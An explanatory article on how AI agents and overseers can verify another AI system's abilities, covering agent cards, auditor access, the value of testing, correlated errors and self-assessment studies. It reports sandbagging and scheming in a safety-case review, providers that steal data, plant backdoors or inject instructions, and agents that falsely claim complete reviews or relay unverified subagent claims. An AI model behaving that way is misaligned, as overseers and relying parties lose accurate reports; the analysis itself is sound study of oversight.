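# Verifying what another AI system can do before relying on it

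## What AI systems claim about themselves, and who checks

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it work in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and looking at the result. Agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, including agents that other companies built and run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect an organisation's agents to deal increasingly with outside parties, some of them unknown. Verifying another AI system means checking what it can do, and what it tends to do, before depending on it. The relying party is the agent, person or organisation deciding whether to depend on the system. The provider is the system offering to do the work, together with whoever operates it.

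*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes an invented but ordinary case. A planning agent has a contract to review and a budget for the work. It splits up the job and searches a registry, a directory of agents for hire, for help with the indemnification clauses, which settle who pays if something goes wrong. One listing offers this service. The agent behind it takes the job and within seconds returns a tidy summary, which the planner puts into the final document.

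The summary is wrong. The model behind the listing is small and cheap, and it writes good legal prose without reliably keeping track of which party indemnifies which. It didn't crash, time out or return a garbled reply, so nothing triggered the usual retry. Mittal calls this kind of fault "confident-wrong". The problem gets worse when agents rely on each other's output. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

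In law, the problem is also hard to discover afterwards. Reid and colleagues contrast law with software, where a program can check much of the output and errors show up quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and a planner that had one available might not have needed the summariser.

### Four claims in one listing

By advertising the skill, the summariser's provider makes four claims, most of them implicit: the system can summarise indemnification clauses, it usually gets them right, it is the system described in the listing rather than a cheaper one under the same name, and it will do the job without, for example, passing the client's contract to someone else. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

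Capability is what a system can do when it tries, with the tools and prompting it will actually have. The tools and prompting matter because an agent's ability does not depend on the model alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish the model from the harness, the software that runs the loop, and from the scaffold, which connects the model to tools and memory and can improve its performance. A relying party can test capability by setting a challenge, a task whose correct answer it already knows or can check. One success shows that the ability exists, unless luck or a leaked answer could explain the result.

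A single failure shows much less about what a system can do than a single success. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a system can distinguish, but not a maximum unless the system cooperates. In the contract case, a model that can tell two clauses apart can always answer as though it could not. If it really cannot, it has to treat them alike, and an examiner who sees the difference will catch this with enough testing.

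Reliability is the probability that a system's result is correct on a stated class of tasks. The class matters because accuracy may be lower on longer contracts or in another area of law. A short run of correct results is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that is right 85% of the time will get five out of five about 44% of the time. Reliability can also change when a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged advertisement, which Mittal calls "drift". A relying party that cannot run many tests may instead accept a capability certificate, a signed statement by a third party that a named system achieved a stated result on a stated test.

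That only helps if the system running is the one named. The best evidence of identity is cryptographic, and its strongest form is remote attestation, a signed hardware report of which software is running inside a protected part of a computer. Such a report can establish that the summariser is the one somebody tested last month, but not whether it summarises well.

The fourth claim concerns propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. This is the testable part of what people loosely call its intent. One success can prove that a system is capable of something, but no finite record of good behaviour can prove that it never leaks contracts, though a single leak would disprove it.

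*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no method can supply finite, checkable evidence of safety for every safe program. In the paper, a gatekeeper reads a program's code and must decide whether the program will ever perform some forbidden act, called "opening the safe". Violations are easy to confirm by running the program until the safe opens. If a method could also confirm safety in every safe case, the gatekeeper could apply it to programs that run an arbitrary computation and open the safe only once that computation finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so the method could identify every computation that never stops, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. One of the paper's examples searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it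 finds one. Running this program for a million steps without the safe opening does not settle whether it is safe, because its safety is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture.

The theorem still allows many particular programs to be proved safe. A time limit also makes the question answerable, although the checker must run some programs for nearly the whole limit. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases come from adversaries and rarely arise by chance. However, this gatekeeper can read the code, which the planner in the contract case cannot do.

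Rare failures are the practical obstacle for someone who sees only a system's outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a system that misbehaves only in certain situations. If those situations make up a share ε of the cases a tester tries, and the tester tries m cases, testing outputs cannot settle whether the system is safe when mε is around one or less. For example, if the summariser mishandles one contract in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 contracts has about a 90% chance of never meeting the problem. Behavioural tests are still worth running because, according to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), they find concrete failures and bound how well a system complies under the test conditions, though not beyond them.

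A relying party that needs more than this has to constrain what the other system does rather than predict it. One way is a verifiable commitment, a promise about future conduct that the relying party can check beforehand is binding.

### How the claims travel

Two formats carry most of these claims between agents. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google released in April 2025, covers one agent delegating work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. A2A centres on the agent card, a machine-readable file that lists an agent's skills for other agents. The provider publishes the card at a fixed address on its own website. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how an orchestrating agent, which splits up a job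 and assigns the parts, fetches the card, feeds its free text to a language model and decides whether to use the provider, without human review. Public use is still low. The same study probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards.

A card has 14 fields, of which eight are required: the name, a description, a version, the interfaces for reaching the agent, the default input formats, the default output formats, "capabilities" and skills. The six optional fields are the provider's organisation, a link to documentation, an icon, two fields about authentication, and signatures. Despite its name, the "capabilities" field records protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its results, and not the agent's competence.

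An A2A agent card lists what the agent can do as skills. Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may have sample requests. The A2A specification describes skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", but provides no field for how likely. It also does not define what any particular skill means, so, as Ghumare notes, a language model or the developer's own routing table has to match tasks to agents. Ghumare calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". If the card is signed, the signature protects it against tampering but does not show that its contents are true.

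The same gap exists when the work comes back, because the provider's own software reports the state of each task. In the A2A specification, "completed" means that the task "has finished successfully", and the wrong summary would still be marked "completed".

The second format belongs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents call tools such as databases, search engines and sometimes other agents. In July 2026, the project reported that its developer kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition has a name, a description and an input schema, and can also have a title, icons, an output schema and annotations. A schema specifies the structure of the data, so a client can check that the summary is text with a field for each party, but not whether the parties have been swapped.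 The protocol's error flag covers problems such as a failed connection or an invalid date, so it doesn't catch false information in a valid format either.

Annotations are the closest thing in either format to a claim about behavior. For example, a tool's provider can mark it as read-only or destructive. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explained in March 2026 that this is because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the tool can do no damage.

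Mittal compared both formats, along with the similar function-calling interfaces that model developers offer, and found that all of them can express how to call a capability but none has a standard field for how often the call succeeds. They also lack standard fields for how success varies with the input, what evidence supports the figure and when that evidence goes out of date. A careful summariser and a careless one can therefore publish identical cards. Registries do not necessarily help. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, its Agent Registry validates an uploaded card against the A2A specification and indexes the skills for keyword search, but neither step would exclude the careless summariser.

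A success rate that anyone can type in is no more informative than an adjective, though a field for it would be easy to add because both formats allow extensions. The relying party needs a signal that carries information because it is harder to send falsely than truthfully, and a false line in an agent card is as easy to write as a true one.

### Who checks, and what they can see

In practice, the checker is a peer agent, an orchestrating agent, a human overseer or an outside auditor. How much any of them can establish depends heavily on what they can see. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a checker sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call traces. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers that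 training produced, and the data used to train it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is an assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm holds the logs, so it can look for a corrupted document or a planted instruction, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can look inside it and test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it has to reconstruct the cause by probing and is much less confident in the answer. The example concerns investigations after an incident, but the same limits apply to someone checking a system before relying on it.

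Peer agents and orchestrating agents get black-box access almost by design. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. A human overseer can usually see some parts of the system but not others. The person responsible for the planner can read every message it sent to the summariser, but not what the summariser did between messages.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders examining the leading developers' systems often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion. An agreement could in principle let an auditor see everything. How much access an auditor needs depends on the stakes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update to an existing model, and grey-box access for a release with a significant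 jump in ability. Even an auditor with deeper access may miss things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never emerges in a developer's controlled tests.

The labels for an auditor's access are also easy to misread. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "gray-box" for access to a model's written reasoning and sampling probabilities, but classes logs separately as "outside-the-box". Anyone who reads that an auditor had gray-box access still needs to find out what the auditor received.

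### Claiming too much and showing too little

Overclaiming is stating more ability than one has, by mistake or for gain. It hurts the relying party, which in the contract case is the planner and, through it, the client who signs the contract. Language models are poor judges of their own competence, as Mittal stresses, so the summariser's card may list a skill the summariser lacks without any intent to deceive.

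An AI system can also understate its abilities by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. This poses little risk to a planner choosing a summariser, since a summariser that does badly on the test won't be chosen. It is a problem for an overseer or auditor who needs to confirm that a system lacks an ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a case. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that a model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to scheme, or work covertly against its developers. The reviewers objected that if the model might have been sandbagging, its low scores were only lower bounds on its ability. They also found the argument circular, because a model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the means and the motive to do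 badly on tests of that awareness.

The same firm can make both errors about one system. It may want to confirm that the summariser can read an indemnity clause and that it cannot break into the store that holds other clients' contracts. A correct summary is good evidence that it can read the clause, but a failed break-in is much weaker evidence that it cannot get into the store, because the summariser may have recognised that it was being tested.

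## Deciding how much to check

Whoever relies on another AI system can test it before handing over a job or check the result afterward. Testing the system gives an estimate of its ability that carries over to later jobs. Checking a result covers only that job but doesn't require such an estimate. The choice depends mainly on how hard it is to tell a right answer from a wrong one and how much damage a wrong answer does before anyone notices.

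### Checking the work instead of the worker

The extreme case is checking everything, which is sometimes possible in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct, without needing to judge how good the AI was at number theory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

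The communities still had to trust the statement of the theorem and the checking software. A flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would be useless, so they took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's file proved exactly that statement. As for the software, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people found a spate of bugs in Lean's core checker and its alternatives during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted. The communities therefore ran several independent checkers, two of which come with their own proofs of correctness. They also worked from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could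 not interfere.

Software with good tests comes close to this. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a JavaScript toolkit of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days. Nobody can carefully read a change that adds over a million lines, so Sumner, who works at Anthropic, relied on the project's existing test suite, which had a million assertions and did not depend on the language of the code. Tests miss any behaviour they don't exercise, so at least two other instances of Claude also reviewed each piece of code, seeing the change but not the reasoning behind it. They caught bugs in code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

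The contract summary from the earlier example has no checker or test suite. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand out work, lists 11 characteristics of a task that a delegator should weigh. The most important for checking is verifiability, meaning how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. The delegator doesn't have to trust the provider when verifiability is high, but when it is low, the delegator needs either a provider it has good reason to trust or expensive oversight. Criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects) then determine how much that trust matters. The summary does badly on all three because it takes a lawyer to find the error, the clause determines who pays, and the client can't unsign the contract. It does better on a fourth characteristic,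 subjectivity, because which party indemnifies the other is a matter of fact. The planner can therefore at least test providers on contracts whose answers it knows.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose making work easier to check through "contract-first decomposition". An agent delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting the task until the available checks can verify each piece. The planner could ask for the exact sentence of each clause instead of a summary, along with the names of the party that pays and the party the clause protects. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the contract, and a human reader can compare one sentence with two names fairly quickly. These checks would still miss a clause that the provider left out, and putting the pieces back together can also introduce errors. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested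 the design, and they accept that some errors will surface only long after a task is closed.

Checking the result also misses harm that isn't in the result. Tomašev and colleagues list providers that do the work properly but steal the data they received, or that deliver working code with a hidden backdoor. A lawyer could confirm every line of the summary without learning that the summariser had passed the contract to a competitor. If the checker is an AI model, a malicious provider can also plant instructions in the work to mislead it.

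The checker can be less capable than the worker, which keeps this approach affordable. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors more often than the leading models, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but caught them reliably when given a varied set of prompts. The method may work less well outside mathematics. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and found that a model's check improved results most on mathematical and logical tasks.

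### What a test of the provider is worth

When checking every result would take too many resources, the relying party has to decide how much to spend on learning about the provider. A test is useful only if its outcome could change the decision about relying on that provider.

Suppose a correct summary is worth 100 to the planner, an undetected error is worth −400, and declining to delegate is worth 0. A good provider is right 95% of the time and a poor one 55% of the time. The planner believes that a provider from this registry is good with probability 0.7 and otherwise poor. On average, delegating to a good provider is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75, and delegating to a poor one is worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 400 = −125. Delegating without checking is therefore worth 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 125 = 15.

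A planner that knew whether a provider was good would hire only good ones, for an expected value of 0.7 × 75 = 52.5. Without that knowledge, its expected value is 15, so no test of the provider can be worth more than the difference, 37.5.

The planner could instead set five tasks with known answers and hire only providers that get at least four right. A good provider passes 97.7% of the time and a poor one 25.6%. This policy is worth 52.5 × 0.977 − 37.5 × 0.256, or about 41.7, where 37.5 is the expected loss from poor providers under blind trust (0.3 × 125). That is 26.7 more than trusting blindly, so the test is worth paying for if it costs less than that.

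Demanding five out of five cuts the poor provider's chance of passing to 5%, but it also turns away nearly a quarter of the good ones, and the value falls to about 38.7. The two policies differ only in how they treat a provider that scores exactly four. Good and poor providers are almost equally likely to get that score (20.4% and 20.6%), so it barely changes the 0.7 probability that the provider is good. Hiring that provider still has an expected value of about 15, which the stricter policy gives up. Hiring at three out of five is worse still, at about 30.2, because most poor providers would pass.

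The answer changes with the stakes. The table keeps everything else fixed and varies the cost of an undetected error.

| Cost of an undetected error | Best choice without a test | Hire at 4 or 5 of 5 | Hire only at 5 of 5 | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 (delegate) | 62.3 | 48.9 | 0 |
| 200 | 49 (delegate) | 55.5 | 45.5 | 6.5 |
| 400 | 15 (delegate) | 41.7 | 38.7 | 26.7 |
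| 1,000 | 0 (decline) | 0.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 2,000 | 0 (decline) | −68.4 | −15.5 | 0 |

When errors cost little, the planner would hire even a provider it knew to be poor, so testing can't change its decision. Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the overhead of negotiating and verifying, and suggest that short, predictable tasks of low criticality should skip the elaborate procedure. The test becomes more valuable as the cost of an error rises to about 490, where the planner is undecided between delegating and declining. Above that, the stricter pass mark is better. Once an error costs more than 1,900, the planner wouldn't hire even a provider it knew to be good, so testing is again pointless.

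At that point the planner has to check the work. A check that catches half the errors has the same effect as halving the cost of an error, provided a caught error costs nothing beyond the lost summary. In the original example, this moves the planner from the row for 400 to the row for 200, and the value of blind trust rises from 15 to 49. That gain of 34 is more than the five-task test provides, and once the planner is using the check, the test adds only 6.5 more. A check that catches 80% of errors would make even the 2,000 case worth taking on. These figures assume that the check never rejects correct work. The planner must also subtract the price of the check from the gain on every contract, but pays for the test only once. If the same provider will handle 100 similar contracts, the test is worth up to about 2,670, and a longer test that supports a stronger guarantee may pay for itself.

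The least certain number in the calculation is the 0.7 share of good providers, which a planner new to a registry would have to guess. If only half the providers are good, trusting one without a test is worth −25, so a planner that can't test should decline. For a planner that can test, the stricter pass mark becomes the better one (25.9 against 20.6). Mittal's market model gives a reason to guess low, because in it unchecked advertising drives good providers out.

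The figure of 400 can also be wrong if the planner counts only its own losses. An operator that loses 200 when a summary is wrong would pay at most 6.5 for a test, even if its client loses another 800. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition on price and speed to push agents to skip checks, and they want verification to be compulsory for certain types of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

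### Chains of delegation

A planner often relies on agents it didn't choose. In Mittal's longer version of the contract example, the planner asks one agent to extract the obligations. That agent hands the clauses to a second, which calls a third to resolve the cross-references. If each agent is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 61% of the time.

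Checking an agent's work at each step makes the whole chain more reliable. If an agent is right with probability r and a check catches a share v of its errors, the remaining chance of failure at that step is (1 − r)(1 − v) by Mittal's formula. For an agent that is right 85% of the time and a check that catches half the errors, this is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The chance that three such steps all succeed is 0.925 × 0.925 × 0.925, or about 79%. If a right answer gains 100 and a wrong one loses 400, delegation breaks even at 80%, so even the checked chain isn't quite worth using.

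The formula assumes that every caught error is corrected, but often a check can only stop the job. In that case the chain delivers a correct answer 61% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time, and stops in the remaining 21%. A single check at the end that caught and corrected half of all wrong final answers would do slightly better than three separate ones, giving a correct answer about 81% of the time, because an answer with two errors would need only one successful catch. But a mistake made three steps earlier may be much harder to spot and repair. Similarly, Reid and colleagues name long plans as a weak area for agents because early errors compound and there is no known best plan to compare with.

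The planner usually cannot run the intermediate checks itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent verify the work of the agent it delegated to and pass a signed statement of the result up the chain. The planner then checks the first agent's work and whether that agent properly checked the second's. The catch rate v then becomes another claim about another system's ability, and they suggest that a trusted third party certify how well each agent monitors its subcontractors.

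### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the figures is valid only if failures at different steps are independent. There is little reason to expect this of language models, because developers train them on much of the same text. If that text rarely includes a certain kind of indemnity clause, or usually misdescribes it, models from different companies are likely to misread the same contract. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training data first among the possible explanations, followed by similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but it did not separate these causes.

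In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A planner that consulted these two for independent opinions would in effect get the same opinion twice.

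More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes this pattern. In it, errors have a shared part and an individual part, and the individual part shrinks faster as models become more capable. Better models would then make fewer mistakes, but a second model would catch a smaller share of those that remain.

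In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that language models judging the same responses often make the same mistakes, so several judges provide less evidence than their number suggests. They had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. They estimate that n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.206 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were individually right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

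Shared errors weaken the checks on a chain, though they do not necessarily make the chain less accurate. If all three agents at 85% failed on the same contracts, the chain would be right 85% of the time, compared with 61% if their errors were independent. Now suppose the planner asks a second agent, also right 85% of the time, the same yes-or-no question about who pays, and a lawyer correctly settles every disagreement. With independent errors, the second agent exposes 85% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it exposes only about 37%, because both agents are wrong on 9.4% of questions instead of 2.25%. If each of three steps has such a check and the steps are independent of each other, the chain is right about 74% of the time, compared with 93% when the two agents' errors are independent. The correlation comes from a different task, so these figures are only illustrative.

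A checker from another company may still make many of the same errors. Lu and colleagues found that models improved results most when checking answers from a different model family and least when checking their own, and that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. But the models they tested had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and varied widely in ability. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker checker may therefore add more independent evidence than a leading model from another company, although it also makes more errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the majority vote was right 91.5%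 of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that three leading models achieved alone.

A planner that cannot measure these correlations can still put a limit on how often the chain fails. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If three agents each fail 15% of the time, the chain fails at most 45% of the time, so it is right at least 55% of the time however the errors overlap. If checks catch half the errors, each agent's failure rate drops to 7.5% and the chain is right at least 77.5% of the time, slightly below the 79% expected if the errors were independent.

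The bound is still only as accurate as its inputs. Someone has to measure the catch rate on the errors this particular agent makes, since a checker that catches half of all errors may catch almost none of the ones that it and the agent both tend to make. The bound also weakens quickly as the chain grows. For seven unchecked agents that are each 85% reliable, the failure probabilities add up to 105%, so the bound gives no information. The planner would learn more by giving the whole chain a few contracts whose answers the planner already knows.

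## Reading a system's description of itself

A provider lists an AI system's skills on an agent card, the system may estimate its chance of success when someone offers it a job, and it usually reports on its work when it delivers the result. Any of these descriptions can be wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. Honest errors are easier to measure than lies, since a researcher can ask a model for a prediction and compare it with the outcome.

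### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the summariser from the contract example gives a probability of success for each contract. It is calibrated if those probabilities match its results. For example, it should get 80% of the contracts right when it gives them an 80% chance. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the contracts it gets right than to those it gets wrong. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

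A system can be well calibrated but unable to distinguish its successes from its failures, or the reverse. A summariser that is right on 60% of contracts and predicts 60% for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the planner can't tell which contracts to send elsewhere. Another might predict 99% for every contract it will get right and 95% for every contract it will get wrong. Its calibration is poor but its AUROC is 1, and a planner with enough past results can learn that 95% means failure. A relying party can therefore use a record of predictions and outcomes to correct for poor calibration, but not to recover a distinction that the predictions never contained.

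### Predictions about a job

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models up to OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately tried to solve them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (an AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better, except that overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

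The second experiment resembles a marketplace for agents. A model received nine contract offers, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. An accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average, while one that knew in advance which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model learned the outcome of each contract it accepted before it saw the next offer.

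The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates. They accepted contracts when the estimate was above a fairly consistent threshold, and they were somewhat averse to risk. But the estimates were too high. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance of success expects to make 60 cents on a contract, but if its real chance is 50%, it makes nothing on average. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5, learned to decline more offers and so earned much more, although they barely improved at telling which tasks they could do. GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts and roughly broke even. A penalty for failure may therefore do little to stop an agent from taking on work that it wrongly expects to complete.

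In the third experiment, the models worked on real software issues and re-estimated their chances of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

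In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second agent would judge an agent's work more soberly. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent wrote a patch, and other agents built on the same model estimated whether it would work. The estimating agents could read the code but not run it. The table gives their average predictions, with the AUROC in brackets.

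| Model | Actual success | Prediction before the work | Ordinary review afterwards | Review that looks for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Reviewers that had seen the finished patch were, if anything, slightly worse at telling success from failure than agents that had seen only the task. With 100 tasks this could be chance, but it happened with all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and named a technical detail that would be hard to get right. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. A planner that uses its own model to check whether a well-written contract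 summary looks right may have the same problem.

Doubts that appeared during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much when the agent was succeeding as when it was failing.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates of success by 12 to 15 points and roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 a task. For GPT, the estimates fell equally on good and bad patches, so the instruction corrected the average but didn't help tell good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the ordinary reviewer's estimates into observed success rates, worked far better. The average gap between predicted and actual success, across groups of similar predictions, was 1 point with Platt scaling and 30 with the bug-finding instruction. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on bad patches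 than on good ones, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Asking all three models didn't help much either. Before the work began, they agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Newer models

Studies from the autumn of 2026 still find large errors, which vary widely between models. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The gaps were 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B, a small model, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, another small model. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in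 none. The summariser in the contract example also runs on a small, cheap model, so a planner makes a serious mistake if it treats the summariser's 88% like a stronger model's.

AI systems can overrate or underrate their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents score their own programs before hidden tests did. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by 20 points on average and often gave themselves about 80% whatever the result. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, with scores in the mid-90s for several programs that passed less than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. A planner that subtracted 20 points from every self-assessment would be about right for GPT-5.5 on average, but would usually push Opus 5's scores even further below its actual results.

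On very hard problems, a model's estimates of its chances can be almost meaningless as probabilities but still useful for ranking the problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. An audit left 87 that were clearly stated and really open. The model gave these an average chance of 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. An estimate that high was about 2.7 times as common among the problems it solved as among those it didn't, which helps in choosing problems when there is only time to attempt a few.

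Some of the gap probably comes from how the list was made. The model picked problems it predicted it would solve, so the list would tend to collect those where it had overestimated its ability. Agent cards can have the same bias, since a provider lists only the skills it believes its agent has.

Training can improve these predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state its chance of eventual success at each step of text games and simulated shopping, and rewarded it when the estimate matched the outcome. The AUROC of its estimates on recorded runs rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this result is less impressive because the step number and output length predicted success about as well in two of the three environments. With those factors removed, the trained estimates still scored 0.63–0.81. In live runs, the agent learned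 which tasks it would fail but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A provider that has trained its agent's confidence on real outcomes can offer a better estimate than one that simply asks the model, but the relying party still needs to know whether those outcomes came from similar work.

### Reports on finished work

An agent's report on finished work ought to be more reliable than a prediction, since the agent has a record of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared such reports with the records. The study gave 12 recent models five jobs that involved reviewing every file in a collection, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in all at once. A file counted as read if the agent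 had seen even one line found only in that file, which is a lenient standard.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

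The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned its coverage, but it described 59% of its incomplete reviews as complete. Grok-4.6 did so for only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but didn't mention the gap in 66%. A report that doesn't mention coverage is therefore no safer than one that describes the review as complete. Making agents delegate parts of the review to subagents increased coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's warning that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When a planner delegates to an agent, that agent may therefore pass on a false report from a subagent the planner didn't choose.

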